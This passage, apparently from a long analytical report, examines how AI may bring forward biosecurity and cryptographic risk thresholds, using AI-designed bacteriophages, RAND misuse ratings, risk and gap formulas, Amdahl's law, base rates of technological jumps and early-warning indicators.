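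A repeat of the same size couldn't distinguish 7 percent from 11 percent, a difference of three people in a group of 77. It could detect a much larger change. In the first survey, the forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

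## AI-designed genomes and the estimates of biological risk

The Active Site trial tested whether a chatbot helps beginners carry out known laboratory procedures. Other AI models are trained on biological data and propose new proteins or whole genomes. In March 2025 an official US committee judged that no such tool could design a new virus. Six months later, researchers in California reported making working viruses with AI-designed genomes, though these viruses infect only bacteria.

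### What the National Academies judged possible

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives a National Academies committee's judgement of what specialised design tools add to the abilities of someone who wants to do harm. The Academies are private, nonprofit institutions that advise the US government, and the Department of Defense sponsored the study.

| Harmful use | Judgement in March 2025 | Main limit |
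|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and similar molecules | existing tools can do this | the harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more dangerous | existing tools may predict a few specific features | too little data, and very complex biology |
| Designing a new virus | no existing tool can do this | no suitable training data known to exist |

The committee thought AI helped most at the design stage. Someone still has to build and test the design, and the committee called physical production a significant barrier.

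It also recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide beforehand which developments should prompt a new review. For example, if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" (a new virus able to copy itself), officials should assess the risk of weapons development.

### Sixteen working viruses

In September 2025 a team from Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, and *Science* published it in August 2026. Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The team used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that the models had learned from more than two million bacteriophage genomes and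 that the team used the natural bacteriophage ΦX174 as a template.

The models generated thousands of candidates, which the team filtered down to about 300. The Decoder's *Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used AI to design new viruses* (2025) puts the number of designs made at 302. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team assembled 285, of which 16 produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria. About 5.6 percent of the assembled genomes therefore worked, but nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates would have.

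Some of the new viruses outperformed ΦX174 in direct competition. A mixture of them also killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, so the team sees a possible treatment for drug-resistant infections.

The models' developers deliberately left viruses that can infect and kill humans out of the training data. In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University call this safeguard commendable but warn that further training could partly undo it. They say it is unclear how easy that would be and how much ability it would restore.

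### Whether the result overturned the assessment

The committee's statement that no tool could design a virus was, taken literally, out of date within six months. A bacteriophage is a virus, and there were enough bacteriophage genomes to train a model on. The committee was describing the tools of early 2025 and made no forecast, but a reader could easily have read the statement as reassurance about the next few years.

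The committee, however, was mainly concerned with epidemics. According to the Academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), a model would need the missing data to design viruses with "specific characteristics that raise national security concerns". The bacteriophage team needed one characteristic, the ability to kill a common laboratory bacterium, and could test for it directly. Predicting how severely a virus would affect people, or how well it would spread, requires data that link genomes to those traits, which the committee found to be scarce.

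The template also makes it debatable whether the team designed a virus from nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as "a significantly modified virus from scratch", which implies both that the team altered an existing virus and that it made a new one.

The result therefore fell mostly outside the committee's main concern, but it weakened one reason for reassurance. It showed that a language model can produce a complete working genome for a small bacteriophage with a natural relative to copy from. Before September 2025, a sceptic could doubt that a model would ever produce any complete working genome, because a single mutation can disable a virus.

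It also came close to meeting the committee's own condition for a new review. That condition doesn't specify what the virus has to infect, so the only doubt is over the word "predictably". Any single design will probably fail, but if each has an independent 5.6 percent chance of working, a batch of 50 has about a 94 percent chance of containing at least one that works. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) shows that in September 2026 the Academies were still pointing readers to the 2025 report for their review of AI in biotechnology.

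### How later assessments rate the tools

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of the most advanced biological AI tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red", indicating high concern, and 15 as "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 received lower ratings.

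The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential. Thirteen of 57 is 23 percent, so this is evidently the same finding and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. According to the report, eight of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5 percent) were fully open source. Another study it cites found that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

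These ratings combine what a tool can do with how easily people can get it. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to use it in an attack. The index covered only leading tools, so its 23 percent figure doesn't apply to biological AI in general.

The international report, published in February 2026, goes further than the Academies did, stating that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. It also cautions that AI-generated designs often fail and that legal barriers make it hard to study whether harmful ones would work. The two assessments are compatible if the international report is about designs on a computer and the Academies' assessment is about working viruses.

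The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can handle the first steps of using specialised biological tools, which could lower the expertise required. The study provides evidence about access to these tools but little about the quality of the results, and it recommends targeted tests of how well agents can design.

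A RAND report of August 2026 described AI-enabled biological weapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk if governments, companies and scientists develop suitable safeguards. The report proposed nine strategies, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The opinion article *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) likewise argued that there was still time to act. The field is small, and several of these assessments come from overlapping groups of people. Guerra is one of Lee's co-authors at RAND, and Hanke, who co-wrote the commentary in *Science*, belongs to the team building RAND's observatory.

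*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of over a hundred national security specialists. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. This result is imprecise because the institute combined the present and the near future in one question and didn't ask for a probability.

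### From a capability to a yearly risk

A "Red" rating isn't a probability either, and AI companies have mostly made safety decisions without probabilities. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A company can follow that rule without estimating how often attacks would happen, but a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or disease surveillance needs at least a rough estimate.

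*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out the usual calculation:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. An attacker has to complete several stages, so the assessor calculates P by estimating the chance of completing each stage, given success at all the earlier ones, and multiplying these chances. If a stage can be completed in more than one way, the assessor needs the chance that at least one of these ways works.

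The paper gives no biological values for N or H, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lone actor with a science degree makes a serious attempt once every four years on average. The laboratory stage succeeds 4 percent of the time, and an attacker who gets past it goes on to cause an epidemic 5 percent of the time. The yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.05 percent. If AI raises laboratory success by 10 percentage points, to 14 percent, the yearly chance rises to 0.175 percent.

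| Input | Invented value | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.25 | past cases, intelligence, reports of misuse |
| Success in the laboratory | 4%, rising to 14% | trials with harmless substitutes |
| Success at all other stages | 5% | mostly expert judgement |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 | past outbreaks and disease models |

The increase is 0.125 percentage points, the product of the 10-point gain in laboratory success, the number of attempts and the chance of completing the other stages. It would be the same if laboratory success had started at 20 percent instead of 4, but going from 20 to 30 percent multiplies the risk by only 1.5, while going from 4 to 14 percent multiplies it by 3.5.

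With 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase amounts to an average of 125 extra deaths a year. With ten million, it would be 12,500.

Trials can measure laboratory success, though imprecisely. The other inputs to the risk estimate are more uncertain, and a larger trial would not narrow them. If serious attempts might happen anywhere from once every two years to once every twenty, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten. If the chance of completing the other stages could also be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 200.

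Evidence about attempts is scarce and hard to interpret. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of its models being used to support biological weapons development between December 2025 and August 2026. Two involved researchers seeking help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable, which some scientists run to prepare for pandemics. The company acknowledged that intent is hard to determine and didn't take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It linked them to "state actors of concern", so they can't be used to estimate the number of lone attackers in a calculation like this one.

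Years without an epidemic of this kind don't help much either, because they can't show whether attempts were rare or merely unsuccessful.

The inputs also depend on each other. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecasting blog post, argues that better odds of success would make weapons programmes more tempting. If AI doubled both the chance of success and the number of attempts, the risk would rise fourfold. An assessor who changed only the success rate would estimate only a twofold rise.

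Forecasters can estimate the yearly risk directly instead of multiplying the inputs, as the experts in the 2025 biosecurity survey did. The experts' median rose fivefold when they imagined AI matching top virologists. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, the superforecasters' median rose less than twofold, from 0.38 to 0.7 percent. Both groups considered the same capability, so much of their disagreement must be about the other inputs, which a direct estimate doesn't show.

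Assessors of cyberattack risk use a similar method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links AI test scores to the chance of success at each step, the number of attackers and the damage per attack, then uses these to calculate expected yearly losses. Cyberattacks are common enough that assessors can check some of those inputs against past attacks, which is hardly possible for deliberate epidemics.

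AI that designs new agents would affect the calculation differently from a chatbot that helps with known ones. It could raise H, because the committee distinguishes between a toxin that causes local harm and a virus that spreads mainly on the basis of scale. But it would also add a stage to the attack, because the new design has to work. The bacteriophage result gives a success rate for that stage, but only for viruses that are harmless to people and closely related to a natural one.

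### Physical testing as a brake

In cryptography, a new method is itself the advance, and researchers can check it on a computer, as they did with the lattice algorithm and the contest circuits. A quantum attack still requires a quantum computer, but researchers don't have to build one to show that the requirements for it have fallen.

The bacteriophage team could learn which of its computer-designed genomes worked only by building them, and 269 of the 285 it assembled failed. Having to build each design also slows the search for better ones. AI agents can score one circuit after another and learn from each result, whereas feedback for a biological model arrives only after laboratory tests. Testing a harmless bacteriophage is unusually simple and needs no human or animal subjects, but no comparable test shows whether a new virus would spread among people.

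Laboratory work limits how much AI-assisted design can speed up a research project. In a hypothetical ten-month project, design takes four months, and building and testing take six. Even if AI made the design instantaneous, the project would take six months, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Further gains would have to come from reducing the laboratory work or doing it faster.

A forecaster should treat laboratory time as a limit that may shrink. The bacteriophage team had to assemble about 18 genomes for each one that worked, and a model whose designs worked one time in five would cut that to about five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that testing AI-generated designs is already much faster than creating designs by hand, and that agents can automate repeated rounds of protein design and testing. The National Academies' committee expected automated laboratories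 to ease the laboratory limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that automation could turn physical obstacles into information problems, which AI is better at solving.

Governments can also intervene before a designed genome is built by requiring checks on orders of synthetic DNA, whereas someone running a published codebreaking algorithm on their own computer doesn't have to order anything. Inglesby and Hanke want the law to make these checks mandatory instead of voluntary, and the committee considered them important but in need of better methods.

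## How far AI-assisted research should move a forecast

A tenfold fall in a requirement can bring a threshold forward by several years or not at all. The effect depends on how large the gap was between requirement and supply, how fast it was already closing, and whether similar falls will follow.

### The cases side by side

| What changed | Size of the change | AI's part | Practical effect | Had forecasters allowed for it? |
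|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits needed for RSA-2048, 2019 to 2025 | 20-fold fall | none credited | smaller machine | yes, if they extended the earlier trend |
| Qubits needed for RSA-2048, 2025 to 2026 | about 7-fold fall for a one-week attack | none credited | smaller machine, but harder to wire | only partly |
| Neutral-atom machine for RSA-2048 | about 13-fold fall in qubit-days | found codes and a decoder | much smaller but slower machine | a competitor says it had similar estimates |
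| Circuit for attacking elliptic curves | about 60 percent below Google's score on the contest's easier task; about a third below for an entry adapted to a full attack | built and refined circuits | faster attack, similar machine | no known forecast |
| Factoring record on ordinary computers | from 829 to 896 bits | adapted software to graphics chips | almost none for RSA-2048 | yes, among specialists |
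| HAWK, a candidate signature scheme | significantly weakened | found the attack | none on systems in use | no, expert reviewers had missed it |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | much slower growth in running time | found the algorithm | none at the sizes in use | no known forecast |
| Withheld weaknesses in encryption | undisclosed | found them | faster migration | no, most forecasts covered only quantum computers |
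| Virology troubleshooting test | AI matched a top team | took the test | better advice for people able to use it | no, it came at least five years early |
| Beginners' success in the laboratory | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | advised participants | modest benefit at most | no, they expected AI to double success |
| AI-designed bacteriophages | 16 of 285 genomes worked | wrote the genomes | new viruses that infect only bacteria | no, a committee had judged that no tool could design a new virus |

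AI has contributed most to work that a computer can check, such as proofs, circuits and written tests. None of these cases shows AI speeding up the construction of quantum computers.

A surprising result need not have much practical effect. The lattice algorithm surprised specialists but threatens no system in use. By contrast, the number of qubits needed to break RSA fell by 95 percent between 2019 and 2025, which was close to what the earlier trend implied.

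The table probably exaggerates how often AI changes a requirement, since companies publicise successful searches and seldom report failed ones.

### From a gap to a date

Suppose that requirement and supply are G orders of magnitude apart, where one order is a factor of ten. Better equipment closes h orders a year and better methods close d orders a year. The wait is then:

Wait = G / (h + d)

In an invented example, a task needs a machine 1,000 times as large as the best one available, so G is 3. The best available machine roughly doubles in size each year (h = 0.3), and better methods cut the required size by 37 percent a year (d = 0.2).

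| What AI does | Calculation | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 / 0.5 | 6 years |
| Causes a single tenfold drop in the requirement | 2 / 0.5 | 4 years |
| Doubles the pace of methods | 3 / 0.7 | 4.3 years |
| Does both | 2 / 0.7 | 2.9 years |

A single drop and a faster pace have similar effects here only because of the size of the gap. The drop saves two years however distant the threshold is. Doubling the pace of methods cuts any wait by 29 percent, so it saves more when the threshold is further away. With a gap of six orders of magnitude, the drop shortens the wait from 12 years to 10, and the faster pace shortens it to 8.6.

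The forecaster must also subtract any progress the forecast already included. If the requirement falls tenfold in a year, which is one order of magnitude, the forecast already included 0.2 of that, so only 0.8 is unexpected. Dividing 0.8 by 0.5 orders of magnitude per year brings the date forward by 1.6 years instead of two.

A forecast of when RSA-2048 will be broken shows how much the pace of methods matters. *Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing* (Jaques, 2025), a conference talk, starts from the 2019 estimate that breaking RSA-2048 takes 20 million qubits, about 200,000 times as many as Google's machine had. If the number of qubits doubles every 18 months and methods don't improve, RSA-2048 breaks in 2052. In the formula, G is 5.3 and h is 0.2, which gives a wait of 26 years. But the number of qubits required had been halving about every 16 months, which makes d about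 0.23. Including this trend cuts the wait to 12 years and moves the date to 2037.

Jaques calculated that more efficient error-correcting codes could bring the date forward to 2039 on their own, and he thought RSA was probably easier to break than the 2019 estimate implied. He expected the newest algorithms to reduce the required resources by no more than tenfold. Gidney's estimate, published a month later, used an algorithm that needed 4.4 times fewer logical qubits, which was within that limit. Better error correction accounted for most of the remaining reduction.

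With the February 2026 estimate, the requirement for a one-week attack had fallen about sevenfold in nine months, or 0.82 orders of magnitude. The old trend would have produced a fall of 0.17, so the other 0.65 was unexpected. The same calculation divides this 0.65 by the combined pace of 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, which brings the date forward by only about a year and a half. Even that assumes that machines with the longer connections this design needs will grow as fast as simpler machines.

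### Telling a single drop from a faster pace

A forecaster can't tell from one drop whether the pace has changed. Some past jumps were isolated, while others were followed by faster progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was so far ahead of its time that nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. In 1987, a new compound raised the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, by as much as 140 years of earlier progress would have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in technology, reports that the record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Book production also sped up after the invention of printing, when its doubling time fell from 104 to 43 years.

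Repeated drops are evidence of a faster pace, but that evidence builds up slowly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tenfold drops come at random, on average once every five years at the old pace and twice as often if AI has doubled it. A forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that the pace has doubled.

| What the forecaster sees | How much the odds change | Chance that the pace has doubled |
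|---|---|---|
| No drop in one year | × 0.82 | 17% |
| One drop in one year | × 1.6 | 29% |
| Two drops in two years | × 2.7 | 40% |
| Three drops in three years | × 4.4 | 52% |

After one drop, the forecaster should count all of it and shorten the expected wait a little further in case the pace is now faster. In the earlier example, a 71 percent chance of a four-year wait and a 29 percent chance of a 2.9-year wait give an average of 3.7 years.

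The cause of a drop in an estimate can show whether AI has raised the pace of research sooner than a count of drops can. Researchers can apply a particular mathematical idea, such as the approximate arithmetic behind Gidney's estimate, to the same problem only once, but they can run a general search tool repeatedly on that problem and on others. If AI has raised the pace, progress on unrelated problems should speed up at about the same time.

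That has happened in mathematics. In July 2026, AI produced a result on the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and Fortune (2026) described it as the latest in a series. AI had already solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry in May 2026. The proofs of that autumn extended the series. Progress on circuits for attacking elliptic curves looks more like a drop followed by a smaller gain.

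A drop can also use up improvements that would otherwise have come later. If a tenfold drop leaves methods improving at half their old pace, the wait in the example becomes 2/0.4, or five years, so the drop shortens the wait by only one year.

### Where the rule fails

The formula is reliable only if the measure behind it is good. The blog post *Extrapolating quantum factoring* takes the largest numbers that quantum computers have factored, 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012 (with shortcuts), and fits several curves to them. If the length of the numbers keeps growing at a steady rate, a quantum computer will break a 1,024-bit RSA key in about 20,000 years, or in about a century if the length doubles every decade. The post rightly mocks such extrapolation, because two points can't determine the shape of a curve. These records are also a poor measure of supply, since builders can make large advances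 in error correction without factoring anything bigger.

The number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 can't keep falling forever. In mid-2026 the one-week attack needed 135,000, about 100 times as many as the 1,200 or so in the best hardware. If hardware doubles every 18 months and the requirement halves every 16, the two meet in 4.8 years at about 11,000 qubits. That would leave only eight physical qubits for each of the 1,400 logical qubits in Gidney's algorithm. Some proposed error-correcting codes for atoms use fewer than eight, but the machine also needs physical qubits to carry out the computation. The requirement will therefore probably fall more slowly as it approaches this limit, unless someone finds an algorithm that needs fewer logical qubits.

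By the same figures, faster methods may now matter less than engineering. If AI doubled the pace of methods and the floor didn't limit the gains, the lines would meet in 3.1 years instead of 4.8. But Gershteyn and Alber allow 2 to 12 years between having enough qubits and running a working error-corrected machine, and that ten-year range is much larger than the 1.7 years AI would save.

Using one average pace also hides the chance of an early date. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Its average is 0.2, for which the formula gives six years. But the two possible waits are 10 years and 4.3 years, so the average wait is about seven years, and there is a 50 percent chance of crossing the threshold within five. Someone planning a defence would care more about that chance than about the average wait.

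Biology needs a different calculation, because an actor must have several things that can't be measured in the same unit. If the actor could get the design in two years, the materials in four and the practical skill in five, the wait is five years. An AI model that provided the design tomorrow wouldn't shorten the wait. Taking two years off the time needed to acquire the skill would shorten it by only one year, because the materials would still take four.

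### When AI speeds up only part of the work

AI may speed up the analysis in a project without speeding up the construction or the experiments. If it makes a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

Time left = s/k + (1 − s)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a project can finish, a principle computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes 30 percent of the work ten times as fast, the project still takes 73 percent of its original time, so a six-year project takes about 4.4 years.

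| Share of the work that AI speeds up | How much faster | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times | 73% |
| 30% | 100 times | 70% |
| 60% | 10 times | 46% |
| 90% | 10 times | 19% |

Making AI faster at the work it already does soon matters less than extending its help to more tasks. For a project to finish ten times as fast, AI has to speed up more than 90 percent of the work, no matter how fast it does that part.

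This formula and the one for the gap can give very different answers from the same facts. In the six-year example, methods close 40 percent of the gap. If AI makes them improve ten times as fast, d becomes 2 and the gap formula gives 1.3 years. Amdahl's law, with 40 percent of the work sped up tenfold, gives 3.8 years. The answers differ because the gap formula lets better methods replace equipment that nobody has built yet, while Amdahl's law assumes that all the equipment work must still happen. Breaking RSA-2048 lies between the two cases, because better methods reduce the size of the machine needed but can't remove the need for one.

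Better designs might shrink the slow share, but AI can also enlarge it by producing more than people can process. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of proof overload, with results arriving faster than people can review them. Computer-checked proofs ease that problem, but someone still has to work out what a theorem means for real systems, as the review of the lattice algorithm showed.

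### Adding other routes

The gap formula gives the wait for one route to a threshold. If there are other routes, the forecaster needs the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a quantum computer has a 10 percent chance of breaking some encryption by a given date, and a new attack run on ordinary computers has a 5 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.5 percent.

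That calculation assumes the routes are independent, which is doubtful if fast progress in AI would help with both. The assumption hardly matters when the probabilities are small. Chances of 10 and 5 percent combine to between 10 and 15 percent, however the routes are related. For chances of 50 and 40 percent, assuming independence gives 70 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent.

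A worse mistake is to treat two steps of one route as separate routes. The lattice attack requires both a far more efficient algorithm and a large quantum computer. If these developments had independent chances of 5 and 10 percent, the attack would have a 0.5 percent chance of becoming practical.

The formula also can't supply a probability for a route nobody has thought of. A forecaster has to estimate that from how often progress has jumped in the past.

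### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts measured sudden advances in years of earlier progress. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 at once, the jump equaled about a century of progress. The group examined 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the power of explosives, and found ten events that had clearly produced more than a century's progress at once. Nuclear weapons, for example, equaled about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive.

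On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a jump that large and clear, or about 2 percent over twenty years. The figure is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It also predates AI that does research, so a forecaster could reasonably start with this figure and raise it for problems that AI can work on without equipment.

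By this standard, the falls in the RSA requirement weren't jumps. At the old pace, a tenfold fall equals a little over four years of progress. Even a moderate jump, as AI Impacts defines it, equals at least ten years of progress, which for RSA would be a fall of about 180-fold. The attack that broke SIKE with an ordinary computer is a better example of the kind of jump the base rate is meant to cover.

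Jumps were more common in measures of a single feature. Of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 13 had a jump worth at least ten years of progress, compared with two of the six trends closer to a product's purpose. Designers can often improve one feature greatly by sacrificing others. The number of qubits is one such feature, and the smallest atomic design needs so few because it takes 120 years to break an RSA-2048 key.

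In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) grouped algorithms by the problem they solve and traced 113 of these families through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Nearly half the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. Algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, unlike hardware, which improved smoothly. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after the initial algorithm.

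A forecaster can use these results as a starting range for d. The last column uses the invented gap of three orders of magnitude and hardware that doubles each year.

| Kind of algorithm family | Yearly improvement | d | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly half of all families | little or none | about 0 | 10 years |
| Median family, for a million items | 15% | 0.06 | 8.3 years |
| Fastest 14 percent | more than 1,000% | more than 1 | less than 2.3 years |

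The median improvement is 6 percent a year for problems with a thousand items and 28 percent for problems with a billion. The requirement for breaking RSA fell faster, at a rate equivalent to an improvement of about 68 percent a year. But that figure includes better error correction, which Sherry and Thompson didn't study.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a smoother pattern. Better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that added up to a fairly even curve over several years. Sherry and Thompson, by contrast, counted only changes in how running time grows with problem size, which leaves out the gradual tuning researchers do between such changes. A forecaster should expect small gains in most years and a rare large one.

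Sherry and Thompson also checked whether overheads cancel the theoretical gains from better algorithms. In the 65 percent of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the number of steps, almost all of the gains were real. The exception was fast matrix multiplication, whose overheads are so large that nobody seems to use the theoretically best versions. The lattice algorithm and the algorithms of October 2026 resemble fast matrix multiplication, so a forecaster who counted each as an ordinary improvement would greatly overestimate d.

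### A forecast with no progress in methods

Sevilla and Riedel's model gives a median date of early 2050 for a quantum computer breaking RSA-2048. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from mid-2039 to mid-2058, alongside their 5 percent estimate for 2039.

They built an index that converts the number of physical qubits and their error rate into an equivalent number of logical qubits. They then fitted one trend to the qubit counts of record-setting superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020 and another to their error rates, and extended both until the index reached 4,100. The index assumes the surface code throughout, so the forecast held error correction fixed as well as the algorithm, and d was zero.

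The index equates each logical qubit with about 4,000 physical ones at an error rate of 0.1 percent, so 4,100 logical qubits correspond to about 16 million physical qubits. Five years later, Gidney estimated that about 900,000 physical qubits would be enough at the same error rate. At Jaques' pace of hardware growth, that reduction brings the threshold about six years closer.

Sevilla and Riedel knew of AI Impacts' base rate for sudden jumps and noted that their model left such jumps out. Including them would change little, since a 0.1 percent chance per year adds less than two percentage points by 2039. The model also left out gradual progress in methods, which made a much larger difference.

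They also warned that the range was not their overall judgement. Their hardware assumptions were deliberately generous, which offsets part of the error. When they used only machines from 2014 onwards, the earliest plausible dates were much sooner, so the choice of data also mattered a great deal.

### Decades of progress in a few years

Forecasters who accept all these formulas can still disagree widely about how AI will change the numbers in them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance quickly.

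The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research work AI can do grows at least 25-fold a year. They think it fairly likely that AI will do as much research as people within two decades, and possibly much sooner. After that, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" assumes that progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work. It calculates that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in effort over that decade. It rounds this up to 1,000, then multiplies by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, for a total of 10,000. In its conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI draws level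 with people.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest step. If a drug trial has to last three years, more thinking won't shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could produce a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. That supports their general claim but doesn't help forecast one threshold, because a century of average progress could include very little on a particular biological obstacle.

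Narayanan and Kapoor think many steps separate what a model can do from its effects on the world. Companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the AI system. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also question the prediction of a century of scientific progress in a decade.

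In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, their critics accept that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but deny that this makes AI an ordinary technology, continuous with earlier inventions. The objection is sound but limited, since a slow start is compatible with either view.

Slow adoption is also much less reassuring about attackers. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Someone with a working codebreaking method needs no customers, training programme or regulator's approval. Defenders do have to change their organisations, and NIST puts the time to integrate a new encryption standard at 10 to 20 years, so slow adoption increases the danger in cryptography. For biology, they rely on other obstacles, namely materials, specialised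 equipment and practical skill.

The mathematical cases support MacAskill and Moorhouse, since AI found an attack on HAWK that expert reviewers had missed and refuted assumptions that had stood for decades. Sceptical judgements in this field have quickly become outdated. In August 2026 the essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" and listed Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis among results that showed both their abilities and their limits. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three months later. Tao judged the pace correctly. According to The Decoder, he predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026.

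The laboratory cases favour Narayanan and Kapoor so far, because beginners gained little from AI and the bacteriophage team still had to build every genome it tested. The evidence from quantum computing supports both sides, because researchers can improve an attack within months but still need a machine that takes years to build.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about s, the share of the work that AI can speed up. For an attack that runs on ordinary computers, almost all the work is research and programming, so s could be close to 1 and a tenfold acceleration is possible. For a quantum attack, s covers the methods and some of the engineering. In biology, s was still small in the 2025 trial, but better advice and automated laboratories could raise it.

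## Which early-warning signs have worked

An early-warning indicator is something observable that tends to change before an actor crosses a threshold. Forecasters can judge an indicator by how much notice it gives, how often it is wrong, whether outsiders can see it, and whether publishing it helps attackers. A few months' notice may be enough to fix a software flaw but not to replace the encryption in a national payment system.

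| Indicator | Notice in recent cases | How it misled | Visible to outsiders? | Does publishing it help attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource estimates | years | some claims were wrong, and some falls assumed different hardware | yes, though Google withheld its circuits | little, without a quantum computer |
| Record demonstrations | little or none | quantum factoring records show almost no progress | yes | rarely |
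| AI test scores | months to a year | virology scores overstated what beginners could do | mostly | rarely |
| Controlled trials | none so far | the main trial was too small to rule out a large benefit | yes, months later | little, if they use harmless substitutes |
| Laboratories' tests before release | weeks to months | hard to judge, because companies seldom report failures | only what companies disclose | yes, if the methods come out |
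| Expert rumour | about a week | included an unsupported claim that RSA had fallen | partly | it can show them where to look |

### Resource estimates and records

Resource estimates gave the longest warning. The published estimate of how many qubits it takes to break RSA-2048 has been falling since 2012, and in mid-2026 the best hardware had about a hundredth of the qubits needed to break it in a week under the latest design. Specialists also caught some of the worst errors quickly, finding the flaw in Chen's 2024 lattice algorithm within eight days.

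The estimates did not predict the attacks on SIKE and HAWK, or the weaknesses behind the December 2026 warnings. Those came from new mathematics, and a resource estimate tracks only the resources that a known attack needs. Publishing even the total resources needed can help other researchers, as when Schrottenloher matched Google's withheld circuits in about two months. Nobody can use such a circuit yet, so the harm is small for now.

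The 2026 factoring records on ordinary computers largely matched what specialists expected. The number of bits that quantum computers have factored is a much worse gauge of progress, because it barely moves until error correction works. Until then, a quantum computer has to finish its calculation before an error ruins it. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per operation, a run of 1,000 operations has a 37 percent chance of avoiding errors, and a run of 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Google's attack on an elliptic-curve key would need at least 70 million Toffoli gates. Making errors ten times rarer would be a major advance, but it would let engineers factor only slightly larger numbers.

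Once error correction works, the number of logical qubits needed to break a key grows roughly in proportion to the key's length. Breaking the 256-bit elliptic curve in use would therefore take about eight times as many logical qubits as breaking a 32-bit one, or three doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take four and a half years, much less time than the world has usually needed to adopt a new encryption standard.

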